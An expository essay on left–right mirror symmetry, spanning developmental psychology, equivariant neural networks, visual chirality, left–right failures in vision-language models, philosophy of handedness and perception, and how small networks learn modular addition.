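The child could also tell whether two letters are the same. Reflection turns a pair of b's into a pair of d's, and a b above a d into a d above a b. The child can therefore say "same" to matching pairs and "different" to mixed ones without breaking the symmetry. If a teacher kept a card with a b on it in view, the child could say "bee" to every letter that matched the card and "dee" to the others. The card is an anchor that supplies the asymmetry the child lacks. Corballis repeats a story that army recruits in Czarist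 Russia were so bad at telling left from right that they had to drill with straw on one leg and hay on the other.

### What children and animals confuse

Children do struggle with mirror images. In one experiment that Corballis describes, three- to five-year-olds had to choose the correct bar from a pair, and the experimenters told them after each choice whether they were right. The children had no difficulty when one bar was horizontal and the other vertical, but they had great difficulty when the bars sloped in mirror-image directions, as did many children aged six to eight. Adults show traces of the same problem. After looking at 2,500 pictures, people were very good at recognising them, but they were as likely to call a picture familiar if it was reversed.

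Another possible explanation for these findings is that mirror images usually show the same thing. A cat is still a cat whichever way it faces, and a wild animal rarely gains anything from remembering which way something faced. Even a completely asymmetric brain might therefore learn to treat mirror images as equivalent. Corballis agrees that treating them as equivalent is useful, and thinks that the body's symmetry is itself an adaptation to a world where the difference between left and right mostly doesn't matter.

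Surgery gives some evidence that the wiring matters too. Corballis and Beale proposed that when one half of the brain stores a memory, the fibres joining the halves pass a reversed copy to the other half. A brain that has seen a b would then store both a b and a d. Beale and colleagues trained pigeons, using both eyes, to peck at a sloping line. The birds pecked most at that line and at its mirror image. Pigeons whose connecting fibres had been cut showed no peak in pecking at the mirror image. It is hard to see why cutting the fibres would have this effect if the birds had only learned that mirror images usually go together.

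Monkeys offer similar evidence. They were much worse at learning to distinguish left–right mirror images than up–down ones, unless surgeons had cut the anterior commissure, a bundle of fibres that connects the frontal and temporal areas of the two halves of the brain. But this finding comes from a later reanalysis of an experiment designed for another purpose. In some studies of cats and monkeys, what one half had learned did not reach the other at all, whereas the reversed-copy theory predicts that it would arrive reversed. The theory is therefore plausible but far from established.

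Most people eventually learn to tell b from d, so their brains can't be perfectly symmetric. Handedness probably helps, since people with weaker hand preferences confuse left and right more often. Learning to read seems to help too. As children learn, a region on the left side of the brain comes to specialise in written words. In brain scans of adult readers, activity near this region drops when the same picture appears twice, even if the second copy is mirrored. For words, mirroring the second copy almost entirely removes the drop. Years of reading a script that always runs the same way have apparently made the brain less symmetric.

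### What happens when a network is exactly symmetric?

Engineers build some artificial networks to be exactly equivariant, so the argument applies to them without approximation. These networks are popular in physics and chemistry. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry, and a network with rotational symmetry built in doesn't have to learn that from examples.

Equivariant networks obey the physicist Pierre Curie's principle that any asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020) give a short proof in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*. Suppose a transformation g leaves the input x of an equivariant network f unchanged, so gx = x. Then g f(x) = f(gx) = f(x), so g also leaves the output unchanged. The output therefore has every symmetry of the input, and perhaps more. In the two-sensor network,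 reflection doesn't change a light that is straight ahead, so the network's turn must equal its own reflection, which is only possible if the turn is zero.

Smidt and colleagues tested this by training one network to move the corners of a rectangle into a square, and another to do the reverse. The first learned quickly, but the second never succeeded, however long they trained it. A quarter-turn leaves a square unchanged but turns a horizontal rectangle into a vertical one. Nothing in the square favors either rectangle, so the second network gave both equal weight, and its prediction for each corner had two peaks.

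They solved the problem by giving the network an additional input at each corner, which started at zero. They trained the network as usual until it stopped improving, then alternated between adjusting its weights and adjusting the new input, each time in the direction that reduced the error. The error depends on the target rectangle, which is less symmetric than the square, so these adjustments can be less symmetric too. The simplest component of the input they found behaves like x² − y². Reflecting either axis doesn't change this quantity, but a quarter-turn reverses its sign because it swaps x² and y². This gave the network the asymmetry it needed to form the rectangle.

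The network remained equivariant, so rotating the square and the additional input together would rotate the rectangle with them. The sign of the input has no meaning on its own, since a network with different weights could produce the same rectangle from y² − x².

Some tasks have more than one right answer. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, consider a ball in a landscape with height x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which has two equally deep valleys at x = 1 and x = −1. A network that respects the reflection can't return just one valley, so it returns their average, x = 0, the top of the hill between them. If both valleys are acceptable, they recommend drawing an extra input at random from a symmetric set, so that the network returns one valley each time, and each equally often in the long run. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. If only x = 1 is correct, the task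 is asymmetric, and the network has to learn that from examples.

Naming letters is a task of the second kind, because English speakers have already agreed which letter is called "bee". A symmetric child could choose by tossing a coin, but would have to remember the result to stay consistent, and that memory would be an asymmetry. Even then, the child's choice would have only a 50% chance of matching everyone else's.

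A symmetric network can also lose more information than its symmetry requires. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) describes shapes that change when rotated but that some equivariant networks represent identically before and after the rotation, which erases the shape's orientation. The kind of features a network uses determines the least symmetry it must add to its representation of a shape, and most equivariant networks add only that minimum. The two-sensor network, for example, loses the light's side if it computes only L + R, but keeps it if it computes L − R.

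### Does the world look different in a mirror?

Even an asymmetric learner needs some asymmetry in what it sees. If every photograph were exactly as common as its mirror image, nobody could do better than chance at telling whether a given photograph had been flipped.

In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is true of ordinary photographs. They distinguish the shape of an object from how often each view of it occurs. A left hand can't be rotated into a right hand, but photographs show left and right hands about equally often, so a hand alone doesn't reveal whether a photograph has been flipped. A hand holding a pencil might, because most people are right-handed.

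Researchers trained networks to tell original photographs from flipped copies, starting with 700,000 Instagram pictures of people. The first network was right 92% of the time, but it relied partly on traces of image compression near the edges. Cropping the pictures at random made those traces harder to use, and accuracy fell to 80%. Many of the most confident answers depended on writing in the pictures, so the researchers repeated the experiment with pictures that contained no text, and accuracy was still 74%. The remaining cues included shirt collars, which usually button on a consistent side, and watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist. On a more varied set of Flickr photographs, the networks trained with cropping were right only 55–59% of the time.

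A network trained to tell portraits from their mirror images reached a surprising 81% accuracy, but only 60% on a different collection of faces. Looking for reasons, Lin and colleagues found that people in the first collection parted their hair in one direction about twice as often as in the other, and that more than two thirds of them looked more towards the left.

Some of the signal may come from cameras instead of the world. Lin and colleagues showed that the usual steps for reconstructing colour and compressing a picture can together leave an asymmetric trace that survives random cropping. A network might detect this trace even though people can't see it. The collars and watches are better evidence that the photographed world is slightly asymmetric, and most of that asymmetry comes from human habits.

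### How vision-language models handle left and right

A vision-language model connects pictures with words. One common type, which includes OpenAI's CLIP, turns a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. *What's left can't be right* (Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque, 2023) reports that these models were 49–52% accurate at left and right, no better than a coin toss, and that larger models did no better.

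They blame the training data. Only about one in 500 captions in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs, contains "left" or "right", and some captions mean the viewer's left while others mean the subject's. The training task also rarely requires the model to tell the two sides apart. The model has to pick the correct picture for "a tiger on the left side" from a small batch, and if the batch contains only one tiger, it can do this without using the word "left".

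In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) examined the internals of ten models of this type. They ran each photograph and its mirror image through the model and split the resulting numbers into an even part, which is the average of the two results, and an odd part, which is half their difference. These correspond to L + R and L − R in the two-sensor network. The even part is identical for a photograph and its mirror image, so any rule based on it alone gets exactly half of such pairs right.

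On clean photographs of two objects, a simple classifier trained on the odd part identified the object on the left 77–99% of the time. But when the models used captions to choose between a photograph and its mirror image, the effect of the caption was no better than chance. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou then searched a million captions for effective wording, and nine of the ten models stayed near chance. These models have the asymmetry needed to tell left from right, but they don't connect it to words. A symmetric child would have a similar problem if they could point to the round side of a letter but couldn't name that side.

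In cluttered photographs, the final list lacked the information altogether, although the numbers for separate patches of the picture still contained it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou propose a repair that is close to an L − R unit. It multiplies each patch's numbers by the patch's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and averages the results. The words "left of" or "right of" in the query then determine only which sign to use. In a search through 118,287 photographs, the repair raised accuracy at distinguishing the requested arrangement from the reversed one to 81–96%, up from 51–53%.

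Newer models that answer questions in sentences do take left and right from the picture, although they still often make mistakes. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 14 models in which every capable model's left–right answers depended on the image. Such models cut the picture into patches and label each with a code for its row and column. The columns are numbered from left to right, so the code isn't symmetric.

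To test how much the answers depend on this code, Cui and colleagues reversed the column numbers and left every pixel where it was. In the main models from three families, this gave the same answer as flipping the picture on 84–93% of the questions. When they removed all the column information, accuracy fell to near chance.

The first result is weaker than it sounds because, with only two possible answers, almost any disruption will sometimes produce the opposite one. Shifting the code by half the width of the picture also changed most answers. Cui and colleagues therefore scrambled the columns at random. Answers changed 19–31 percentage points more often when the scrambling reversed the order of the two objects. This suggests that the models use the order of the columns, but some of the effect comes from disruption alone.

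In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) show how training can create such an asymmetry. They trained a small model on rows of ten pixels containing one or two objects, with captions stating which object is on the left. The model learned to name the order even of two objects it had never seen together. One of its components gave steadily more weight to objects further to the right, whatever the objects were. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the effect of position that produced this weighting, accuracy fell to about 50%.

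### A missing asymmetry or a missing skill?

A system that lacks only the asymmetry should give the same answer to a picture and its mirror image, but have no special trouble with up and down. In the photograph search, the unrepaired models also scored close to 50% on "above" and "below", which left–right symmetry can't explain. These models seem to be bad at relations in general. Hoehing and colleagues suspect that the models' better scores on some other relations come from learned patterns of what is likely, such as a cow being on the grass instead of under it.

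Training on mirrored pictures could still make a model worse at telling left from right. Engineers often flip training pictures at random to get more variety from the same data. If they flip half the pictures and leave the captions unchanged, "a dog to the left of a sofa" will accompany both arrangements equally often, so training will not teach the model to distinguish "left" from "right". *Augment the Pairs* (2023) recommends not flipping a picture whose caption contains either word, because swapping the words can also introduce errors. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) notes more generally that this kind of training can discard useful information whenever a picture and its transformed version are not equally likely.

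But flipping is probably not the main cause. It wouldn't explain the trouble with above and below, and its effects can be undone. Lin and colleagues started with a network trained to recognise objects, a task for which random flips are common, and it still learned to spot flipped photographs with further training. Adding more captions about position doesn't seem to be enough to fix the problem. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 models from scratch with increasing shares of captions that stated a true spatial relation. Even when every caption stated one, left–right accuracy stayed at about 50%, and the models still represented the words "left" and "right" almost identically.

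Harder spatial tasks require more than an asymmetry. *LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the positions, movements and rotations of objects in artificial scenes. People were nearly perfect, while the models matched them only on the two simplest tasks, and even the best models scored near zero on several others. The models date from mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

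The remaining mistakes in Cui and colleagues' models also look like a lack of skill. Most occurred because a model gave the same answer whichever object the question was about. If a cup is to the left of a plate, the plate is to the right of the cup, but such a model outputs "left" both times. It may have mislocated one of the objects or failed to track which one the question was about.

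## What makes an experience or a state about left rather than right?

In 1768 Immanuel Kant argued that hands pose a puzzle about space. Suppose someone writes down the distance between every pair of points on a left hand. As Huggett (2024) points out in *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There*, a builder who followed this list could make either a left hand or a right hand, since both would match all the listed distances.

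A left hand and a right hand are incongruent counterparts, which are mirror images that no rigid motion (sliding or turning) within their space can make coincide. A ball has no incongruent counterpart because it has a plane of mirror symmetry, and a rigid motion can make any such object coincide with its mirror image. Reflection preserves every distance, so it is an automorphism of space, and a description that mentions only distances is true of both hands or of neither.

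Kant imagined a universe containing only one hand. He thought the hand would still have to be either left or right, and concluded that which it is depends on how it relates to space as a whole. But it is unclear why a lone left hand would relate to space as a whole differently from a lone right hand. Cutter takes this objection from John Earman in *A Puzzle About the Experience of Left and Right*.

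Most philosophers now choose between two other views. On the intrinsic view, being left is a property a hand has by itself, like having five fingers. On the relational view, a hand is left only because of its relations to other things, such as the gloves it fits. "A universe with only a left hand" and "a universe with only a right hand" would then describe the same universe.

Huggett applies the relational view to a universe with many hands of the same size and shape. The hands fall into two classes, and two hands can coincide only if they are in the same class. Which class people call "left" is a convention. A glove belongs to the class whose hands it fits. A screw has the same handedness as a hand if turning it the way the fingers curl drives it in the direction of the thumb. Saunders (2007), in *Mirroring as an A Priori Symmetry*, agrees with Oliver Pooley that an object becomes a standard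 for "left" only because people call it "left", just as Kant was Immanuel Kant only because people called him that.

### Turning a left hand into a right hand

The letters b and d are incongruent counterparts as long as they stay flat on the page. If you lifted the d off the page and turned it over, it would fit exactly on the b. A left hand could turn into a right hand in the same way if space had a fourth dimension.

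Cutter uses rotation in four dimensions to argue for the relational view. A four-dimensional space could contain exact duplicates of a person's left and right hands. Rotating one duplicate in that space could make it coincide with the other, and rotating an object doesn't change what it is like in itself. So the two duplicates are intrinsically the same, and so are the original hands.

The argument also works in a three-dimensional space with an unusual overall shape, which matters because someone might object that a hand in four dimensions would not be a true duplicate of an ordinary hand. A Möbius strip is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends joined. If the strip has no thickness, a d that slides once around it comes back as a b. Mathematicians call such spaces non-orientable, and there are three-dimensional ones in which a left hand could return from a long journey as a right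 hand. The region around the hand could be exactly like ordinary space, so it is hard to see why a hand there couldn't be a duplicate of an ordinary one.

Josh Parsons defends the intrinsic view by proposing that hands in a non-orientable space have a third shape, which is neither left nor right. Cutter replies that if this shape is intrinsic, a hand with it could exist beside an ordinary left hand and an ordinary right hand. Suppose this third hand coincides with the right hand, then moves until it coincides with the left hand. If the right hand moved with it the whole way, the right hand would also end up coinciding with the left hand, so the right and left hands would have the same shape.

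These arguments seem strong to me only if rigid motion preserves an object's intrinsic shape, which is about as safe as any assumption in geometry.

### Explaining left to a distant correspondent

Suppose people on Earth exchange radio messages with someone on a distant planet, and neither can see anything the other sees. They can agree on "up" as the direction away from the ground and "forward" as the direction in which eyes face. Can they also agree on "left"? The science writer Martin Gardner called this the Ozma problem. *Right versus left* (2024), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, poses it for a symmetrical Martian, and its author reports having seen no definition of "left" or "right" that is independent of human bodies.

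Sending a picture as a series of pulses doesn't help, because the correspondent would need to know which side each row starts on. Experiments don't usually help either. Saunders imagines an apparatus that rings a bell if a foot fits the shoe inside it. The mirror image of the apparatus rings its bell for the mirror-image foot, so if the correspondent built everything the wrong way round, every result would still agree with the description from Earth.

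The same would be true of any experiment if reflection left all the laws of physics unchanged. Newton's laws of motion and Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism do stay the same under reflection, but 4 gravitons' *Alice Through the Parity Glass* (2021) explains that the weak nuclear force, which causes a kind of radioactivity called beta decay, is an exception. Physicists first demonstrated this exception, called parity violation, in 1957.

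It gives the correspondent a recipe:

1. Put some cobalt-60, a radioactive form of cobalt, in a strong magnetic field and cool it almost to absolute zero, so that most of its nuclei spin in the same direction around the same axis.
2. Find the end of the axis from which more electrons come out.
3. Look at the nuclei from that end. The direction in which they spin, which the correspondent can work out from the current in the magnet, is what people on Earth call clockwise.
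4. The top of a wheel that turns clockwise moves to the right. Left is the other way.

A correspondent made of antimatter would get the wrong answer, because anti-cobalt emits positrons (the antimatter counterparts of electrons) in the mirror-image pattern. The two sides would first have to check that they are made of the same kind of matter, which they could do by comparing the decays of particles called kaons.

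### Why the recipe doesn't make handedness intrinsic

Geoffrey Lee suggests that parity violation is evidence for the intrinsic view. He argues that if handedness were only a relation, a law that differed for left and right would have to refer to a particular object as its standard, and fundamental laws don't seem to do that.

Baker (2012), in *"The Experience of Left and Right" Meets the Physics of Left and Right*, replies that the law only has to relate decays to one another. In simplified form, every beta decay that produces an electron has the opposite handedness to every decay that produces a positron. People call one of the two groups "right-handed" by convention. They can teach that convention only by pointing to something like a right hand. If the whole universe, speakers included, were mirror-reversed, all of this would still be true. Experiments have shown that decays of opposite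 handedness behave differently, but not that either kind is right-handed in itself.

Pooley (2002), in *Handedness, parity violation, and the reality of space*, accepts that the relational view can accommodate parity-violating laws, as in Baker's reply, but only by making them non-local. A decay in one galaxy has to match decays in another, although nothing nearby determines its direction. In *Reflections on parity nonconservation*, Huggett argues that these laws require spacetime itself to have an orientation, which is a distinction between the two handednesses that is consistent everywhere. That would bring back something like Kant's view, but a hand would still be left because of its relation to spacetime, not because of its shape alone.

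Parity violation therefore lets a description single out the left side, but only by relating it to radioactive decays. Our eyes and brains don't use these decays to tell left from right, so something else must make the experience of a flash on the left about left rather than right.

### Striped Lefty and Striped Righty

In *The Experience of Left and Right*, Lee asks what a mirror-image copy of a person would experience. He assumes that if two situations are physically identical, the people in them have the same experiences.

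To show what the relational view implies, he imagines a man called Striped Lefty, whose head is red on the left and white on the right. When Lefty looks at a room, an image of it appears on his forehead. His experience depends only on which parts of the image fall on red and which on white. Striped Righty is Lefty's mirror image, with white on the left and red on the right.

| Observer | Room | Image on red | Image on white |
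|---|---|---|---|
| Striped Lefty | bed on the left, kite on the right | bed | kite |
| Striped Lefty | kite on the left, bed on the right | kite | bed |
| Striped Righty | bed on the left, kite on the right | kite | bed |
| Striped Righty | kite on the left, bed on the right | bed | kite |

When Righty looks at the first room, his forehead is in the same state, apart from reflection, as Lefty's when Lefty looks at the second room. On the relational view, reflecting the whole situation makes no physical difference. Righty therefore experiences the first room as Lefty experiences its mirror image.

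Lee thinks the same holds for real people. If someone with closed eyes had a perfect mirror-image copy, and both then opened their eyes and looked at a sign that said "MIT", the copy would have the experience the original has when looking at "TIM". The copy could still reach for things and find its way around a room. Familiar writing and places would look reversed at first, but Lee expects the copy could get used to them without the underlying experience reversing.

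### A symmetric observer

The argument has an odd consequence for Simon, a man Lee imagines whose body and brain are perfectly symmetric before he looks at anything. Reflecting Simon changes nothing, so Simon looking at a sign that reads "MIT" is the mirror image of Simon looking at one that reads "TIM". On the relational view, these are physically the same situation, and his experiences of the two signs must be the same.

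Like the symmetric child in the previous section, Simon could walk towards an object on either side but couldn't name the side. Lee compares his experience to that of a colour-blind person, whose experiences are less specific about colour, and who doesn't see red things as green or green as red. Simon's experiences would be less specific about left and right.

This becomes harder to believe if Simon sees "MIT" and then "TIM". He can tell that the second sign is different and would say it looks different. Yet he would have had the same sequence of experiences if the signs had come in the opposite order. Lee suspects that a defender of the relational view would have to make the difference between left and right depend on memory, and he counts this against the view.

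The alternative is that handedness is intrinsic and affects experience directly. Lee finds this odd too, because a reflection is a rotation in a space with one more dimension, and few people would expect their experiences to change if the whole universe rotated. He also borrows a thought experiment from Ned Block and Arnold Zuboff, in which someone separates a person's brain cells but connects them by radio, so that the cells keep firing exactly as before. If the person's experiences don't change, the spatial arrangement of the cells doesn't matter, and neither does its handedness. Lee doesn't choose between the two views.

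Baker shows that people can't infer that their brains are asymmetric just from having ordinary experiences of left and right. They seemingly could if Simon's experiences would lack left and right, but he might have the usual "MIT" experience whichever sign was in front of him. His experience would then be specific but unreliable. Baker also describes Triangle Man, who has a symmetric brain and lopsided triangular eyes. His eyes could give his brain a positive charge when he sees "MIT" and a negative charge when he sees "TIM". Neither charge makes the brain asymmetric, but the two states are physically different and could produce different experiences. So a reliable perceiver of left and right needs an asymmetry somewhere, but not necessarily in the brain.

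### Cutter's twin on Mirror Earth

Lee's mirror-image copy looks at the same sign as the original. Cutter instead imagines reflecting the surroundings too. Somewhere there is a Mirror Earth, where hearts are on the right and people read English from right to left. A woman on Earth sees a flash on the left of a black screen, while her mirror-image twin sees a flash on the right of hers. Cutter argues that the following four claims are all plausible but can't all be true:

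- **Same experience:** the twin's experience feels exactly like the woman's.
- **Symmetry:** the two experiences are either both accurate or both inaccurate.
- **Veridicality:** the woman's experience is accurate.
- **Link between phenomenology and content:** anyone whose experience feels exactly like the woman's is seeing accurately only if there is a flash on their left.

If the woman's experience is accurate, then by symmetry the twin's is too. The twin's experience feels the same, so given the link, it is accurate only if there is a flash on the twin's left, but her flash is on the right.

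The relational view supports the first claim, the one people most often want to reject because they are tempted to imagine the twin's experience as a reversed picture. On this view, the woman and her twin are physical duplicates in duplicate surroundings. If the universe had a plane of symmetry far beyond the visible galaxies, with Mirror Earth on the other side, the two would be alike even in their relations to everything else, so a difference in experience would have no physical basis. The 2026 essay *does it feel any different to be reverse chiral life* reaches the same conclusion for a universe without parity violation.

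Rejecting physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts, doesn't help much. Even if experience is something more than brain activity, laws presumably connect the two, and Cutter sees no reason for those laws to treat the twins differently. Parity violation rules out an exact Mirror Earth under the actual laws of physics, but a nearly exact one would be enough, unless tiny differences between particles could reverse how a flash looks.

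Rejecting symmetry is even less promising, because if the twins differ only in which side of the universe they are on, nothing could make one of them correct and the other mistaken. The remaining options are to reject veridicality or to reject the link.

### Is anything really on the left?

Cutter tentatively prefers to reject veridicality, using an idea that David Chalmers developed for colour. According to Chalmers, a red-looking experience presents a primitive redness that nothing actually has. Apples might have had it in the Garden of Eden, so he calls it Edenic redness. The experience also represents whatever physical property normally causes it, and apples do have that property.

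On this view, both twins experience the flash as being on the "Edenic left". Nothing is ever there, so in this respect both are mistaken. In the ordinary sense, the woman's experience represents a flash on her left and the twin's represents a flash on her right, and both are correct. The ordinary contents can differ even though the twins are exactly alike, just as "Australian" would refer to people from different countries on the two planets.

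This solves the puzzle, but it has the serious drawback of implying that vision misleads people about positions as well as colours. Many philosophers already accept that colours are not quite as they appear, but find it reassuring to think that shapes and positions are. Chalmers, in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, rejects a simpler version in which experiences of left represent only the Edenic left, because every claim that something is on the left would then be untrue. He thinks the version with two kinds of content would be better if left and right felt different in themselves, but he doubts that they do.

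### Can the same experience represent different sides?

Chalmers prefers to drop the link. Suppose doctors fit a newborn with lenses that swap left and right, and they also swap the left and right connections for every other sense and for the muscles. Chalmers thinks the child would not be under a lifelong illusion. If such an illusion were possible, nobody could be sure that evolution hadn't crossed the same connections in all of us.

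He concludes that an experience represents whichever side normally causes it, a view he calls left–right functionalism. The cause is an anchor in the sense used earlier. The woman and her twin have the same experience, but flashes on the left cause it in her and flashes on the right cause it in her twin. Her experience therefore represents left and her twin's represents right, so both see accurately.

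This conflicts with intentionalism, the view that how an experience feels consists in what it represents. Block's Inverted Earth thought experiment raises a similar difficulty for colour. A traveller wearing colour-inverting lenses moves to a planet where all colours are inverted, so grass there is red but still looks green to her. Block thinks her green-looking experiences eventually come to represent red. His argument against intentionalism assumes that her experiences stay the same and that their content changes, and both assumptions are disputed. Cutter's puzzle needs only the weaker assumptions that exactly similar people have the same experiences and are equally accurate.

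An intentionalist could try to save the theory by saying that the woman's experience represents the flash as nearer to the hand with her wedding ring. The twin wears her ring on the other hand, so the same content would be accurate for her. A similar move works well for size. Experiences on a planet where everything was twice as big, including the people, could still be accurate if they represented only relative sizes. But Cutter doubts that a ring, a freckle or the position of the heart explains why a flash on the left looks different from one on the right. Someone who sits as symmetrically as possible and isn't thinking about her hands still notices the difference.

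He thinks a better option comes from Sydney Shoemaker's theory of colour. The experience would represent the flash as having an "appearance property", roughly a disposition to cause that kind of experience in the person looking. Both flashes have it, so both twins are right. But a glove that looks left-handed and one that looks right-handed seem to differ in a way that has nothing to do with observers. If the looks are only dispositions to cause experiences, it is hard to explain why the gloves must really be of opposite handedness.

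Cutter concludes that either intentionalism is false, and the same experience can have different contents, or the spatial properties that people perceive are mind-dependent (as on Shoemaker's theory) or illusory (as on the Edenic theory).

### Do left and right feel different at all?

Chalmers also tentatively suggests that experiences of left and right differ only in their associations, memories and connections with action, not in themselves. This would avoid the choice, because the woman's experience would then represent only that there is a flash on one side or the other, which is true for both twins.

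His argument starts with Simon in a perfectly symmetric universe. A random quantum event produces a flash on one side of him. On the relational view, a flash on his left and a flash on his right would be the same physical outcome, because they would be mirror images. If the two flashes would feel different, one physical state would have to correspond to two different experiences.

Cutter finds the proposal incredible. He thinks introspection makes it obvious that a flash on the left looks different from a flash on the right, and says that most of the philosophers of mind he has asked agree. He also points out that the proposal implies that, if the flash were on the woman's right, her belief that it was on her left would be false but her experience would still be accurate. That seems wrong, because she formed the belief simply by accepting what she saw.

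Chalmers's argument about Simon doesn't settle the matter for ordinary people, whose brains are asymmetric. Their responses to the two flashes aren't mirror images, so the flashes could feel different without violating the relational view. This reply requires rejecting the idea that reflecting a person's physical state always reverses the experience, but anyone who accepts that the twins have the same experience has already rejected it. Chalmers considers the reply and finds it unattractive. It does mean that Simon's two flashes would feel the same while ours feel different, even if his brain otherwise worked much like ours.

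Chalmers can explain part of the introspective evidence. If a flash on one side follows a flash on the other, the second feels different because the person remembers the first. When there is no memory of an earlier flash, he doesn't find it hard to deny that left and right feel different. He also takes seriously the fallback view that left and right feel different within one person, but that there is no fact about whether two people's experiences are the same or reversed.

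Cutter's conclusion therefore depends on an introspective judgment that Chalmers doesn't share. I expect most people would side with Cutter about the flash, but an informal poll of philosophers is weak evidence for a claim so important to the argument.

### Robots that are mirror images

Much of this applies to systems that have no experiences. Suppose a robot has a camera, two wheels and a unit that becomes active when a lamp is on the robot's left and makes it turn left. If an engineer builds the robot's mirror image, the corresponding unit becomes active when the lamp is on the right and makes the second robot turn right. The two robots can run the same program and contain the same numbers.

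Both robots turn towards the lamp, so there is no reason to say that only one represents the lamp's position correctly. The unit has the same place in both robots' programs, but it represents left in one robot and right in the other. This is Cutter's puzzle without the experiences, and it is much easier to solve. Nobody has an introspective reason to insist that a certain pattern of numbers must represent left, so the obvious claim to reject is the one linking state to content. Chalmers's functionalism also applies to the robots if we replace "experience" with "state", because the camera and wheels connect each unit to a particular side.

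Baker's point about reliability also applies here. The asymmetry a robot needs to name the two sides could be in its camera, which might send each row's pixels in a fixed order. The chip that processes them could have any shape, because only its connections affect the calculation.

The disputes about Edenic left, appearance properties and whether left and right feel different don't apply to the robot, because they concern how things seem to someone. But a theory that relies on normal causes still needs an account of which causes are normal. If the engineer swaps the left and right connections to both the robot's camera and its wheels, a lamp on the right will activate the unit that used to respond to the left, and the robot will still turn towards the lamp. The unit might represent the right immediately, or only after the new arrangement has lasted for some time. Chalmers expects the content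 of a traveller's colour experiences to change gradually on Inverted Earth, with a period in which it is indeterminate or divided between red and green.

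## What do the circles in networks trained on modular addition represent?

The two mirror-image robots differ by a single swap. Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, allows many more swaps. Researchers know in detail how small neural networks learn it, so they can compare the task's symmetries with what training produces.

In modular addition, a network takes two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. If p is 7, then 2 + 3 = 5 and 6 + 2 = 1. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, which is a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. In this format, 3 is no more similar to 4 than to 6, so the network has to learn from examples how the numbers are related.

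### Adding by turning a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

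By then the network had placed the numbers around several circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at angle 2πka/p, so counting from 0 up to p goes round k times. Writing w for 2πk/p, the network adds in four steps:

1. Its embedding, a learned list of values for each number, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
2. The middle layers combine these using two identities from trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The results are the coordinates of the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, which takes care of the remainder.
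3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score peaks at 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds the scores from its different circles and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

Step 2 needs products, but a neuron mostly adds its inputs. A neuron that squares a sum produces the product xy, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², and the x² and y² terms can cancel across neurons. Nanda and colleagues found something close to this. For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a second-degree formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity.

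The table shows the scores for 2 + 3 when p = 7.

| Circle | 5 (right) | 4 and 6 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each circle gives a fairly high score to two wrong answers, but these differ from circle to circle, so the right answer stands out when the scores are added. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a trade-off in which higher frequencies have sharper peaks but more of them.

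With p = 113, a single circle would give the right answer a score only 0.0015 higher than that of the best wrong answer. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network's scores. Deleting any of the five made its predictions much worse, while deleting everything else improved them, cutting the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the circles.

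The result doesn't depend on one training method. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition mod 31 with many learning rules. Every network that memorised the training set and later learned to handle new pairs added angles in this way, although the effective number of neurons involved ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicates the original result for addition mod 113 and extends it to other operations with a similar algebraic structure.

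### Renaming the numbers

If we multiply each number from 0 to 6 by 3 and take the remainder after division by 7, then 0 stays 0, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 6, 3 becomes 2, 4 becomes 5, 5 becomes 1 and 6 becomes 4. The sum 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 6 + 2 = 1, which is also true modulo 7. Every other true sum also stays true, because 3(a + b) = 3a + 3b. No two numbers become the same number, because multiplying by 5 undoes the change (3 × 5 = 15, which leaves remainder 1).

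Multiplication by 3 is therefore an automorphism of addition mod 7, and so is multiplication by any number from 1 to 6. There are no others, because where an automorphism sends 1 determines where it sends 1 + 1, and so on. Zero forms an orbit by itself because it is the only number that changes nothing when added. The other six numbers form a single orbit, so no description in terms of addition can distinguish 1 from 3.

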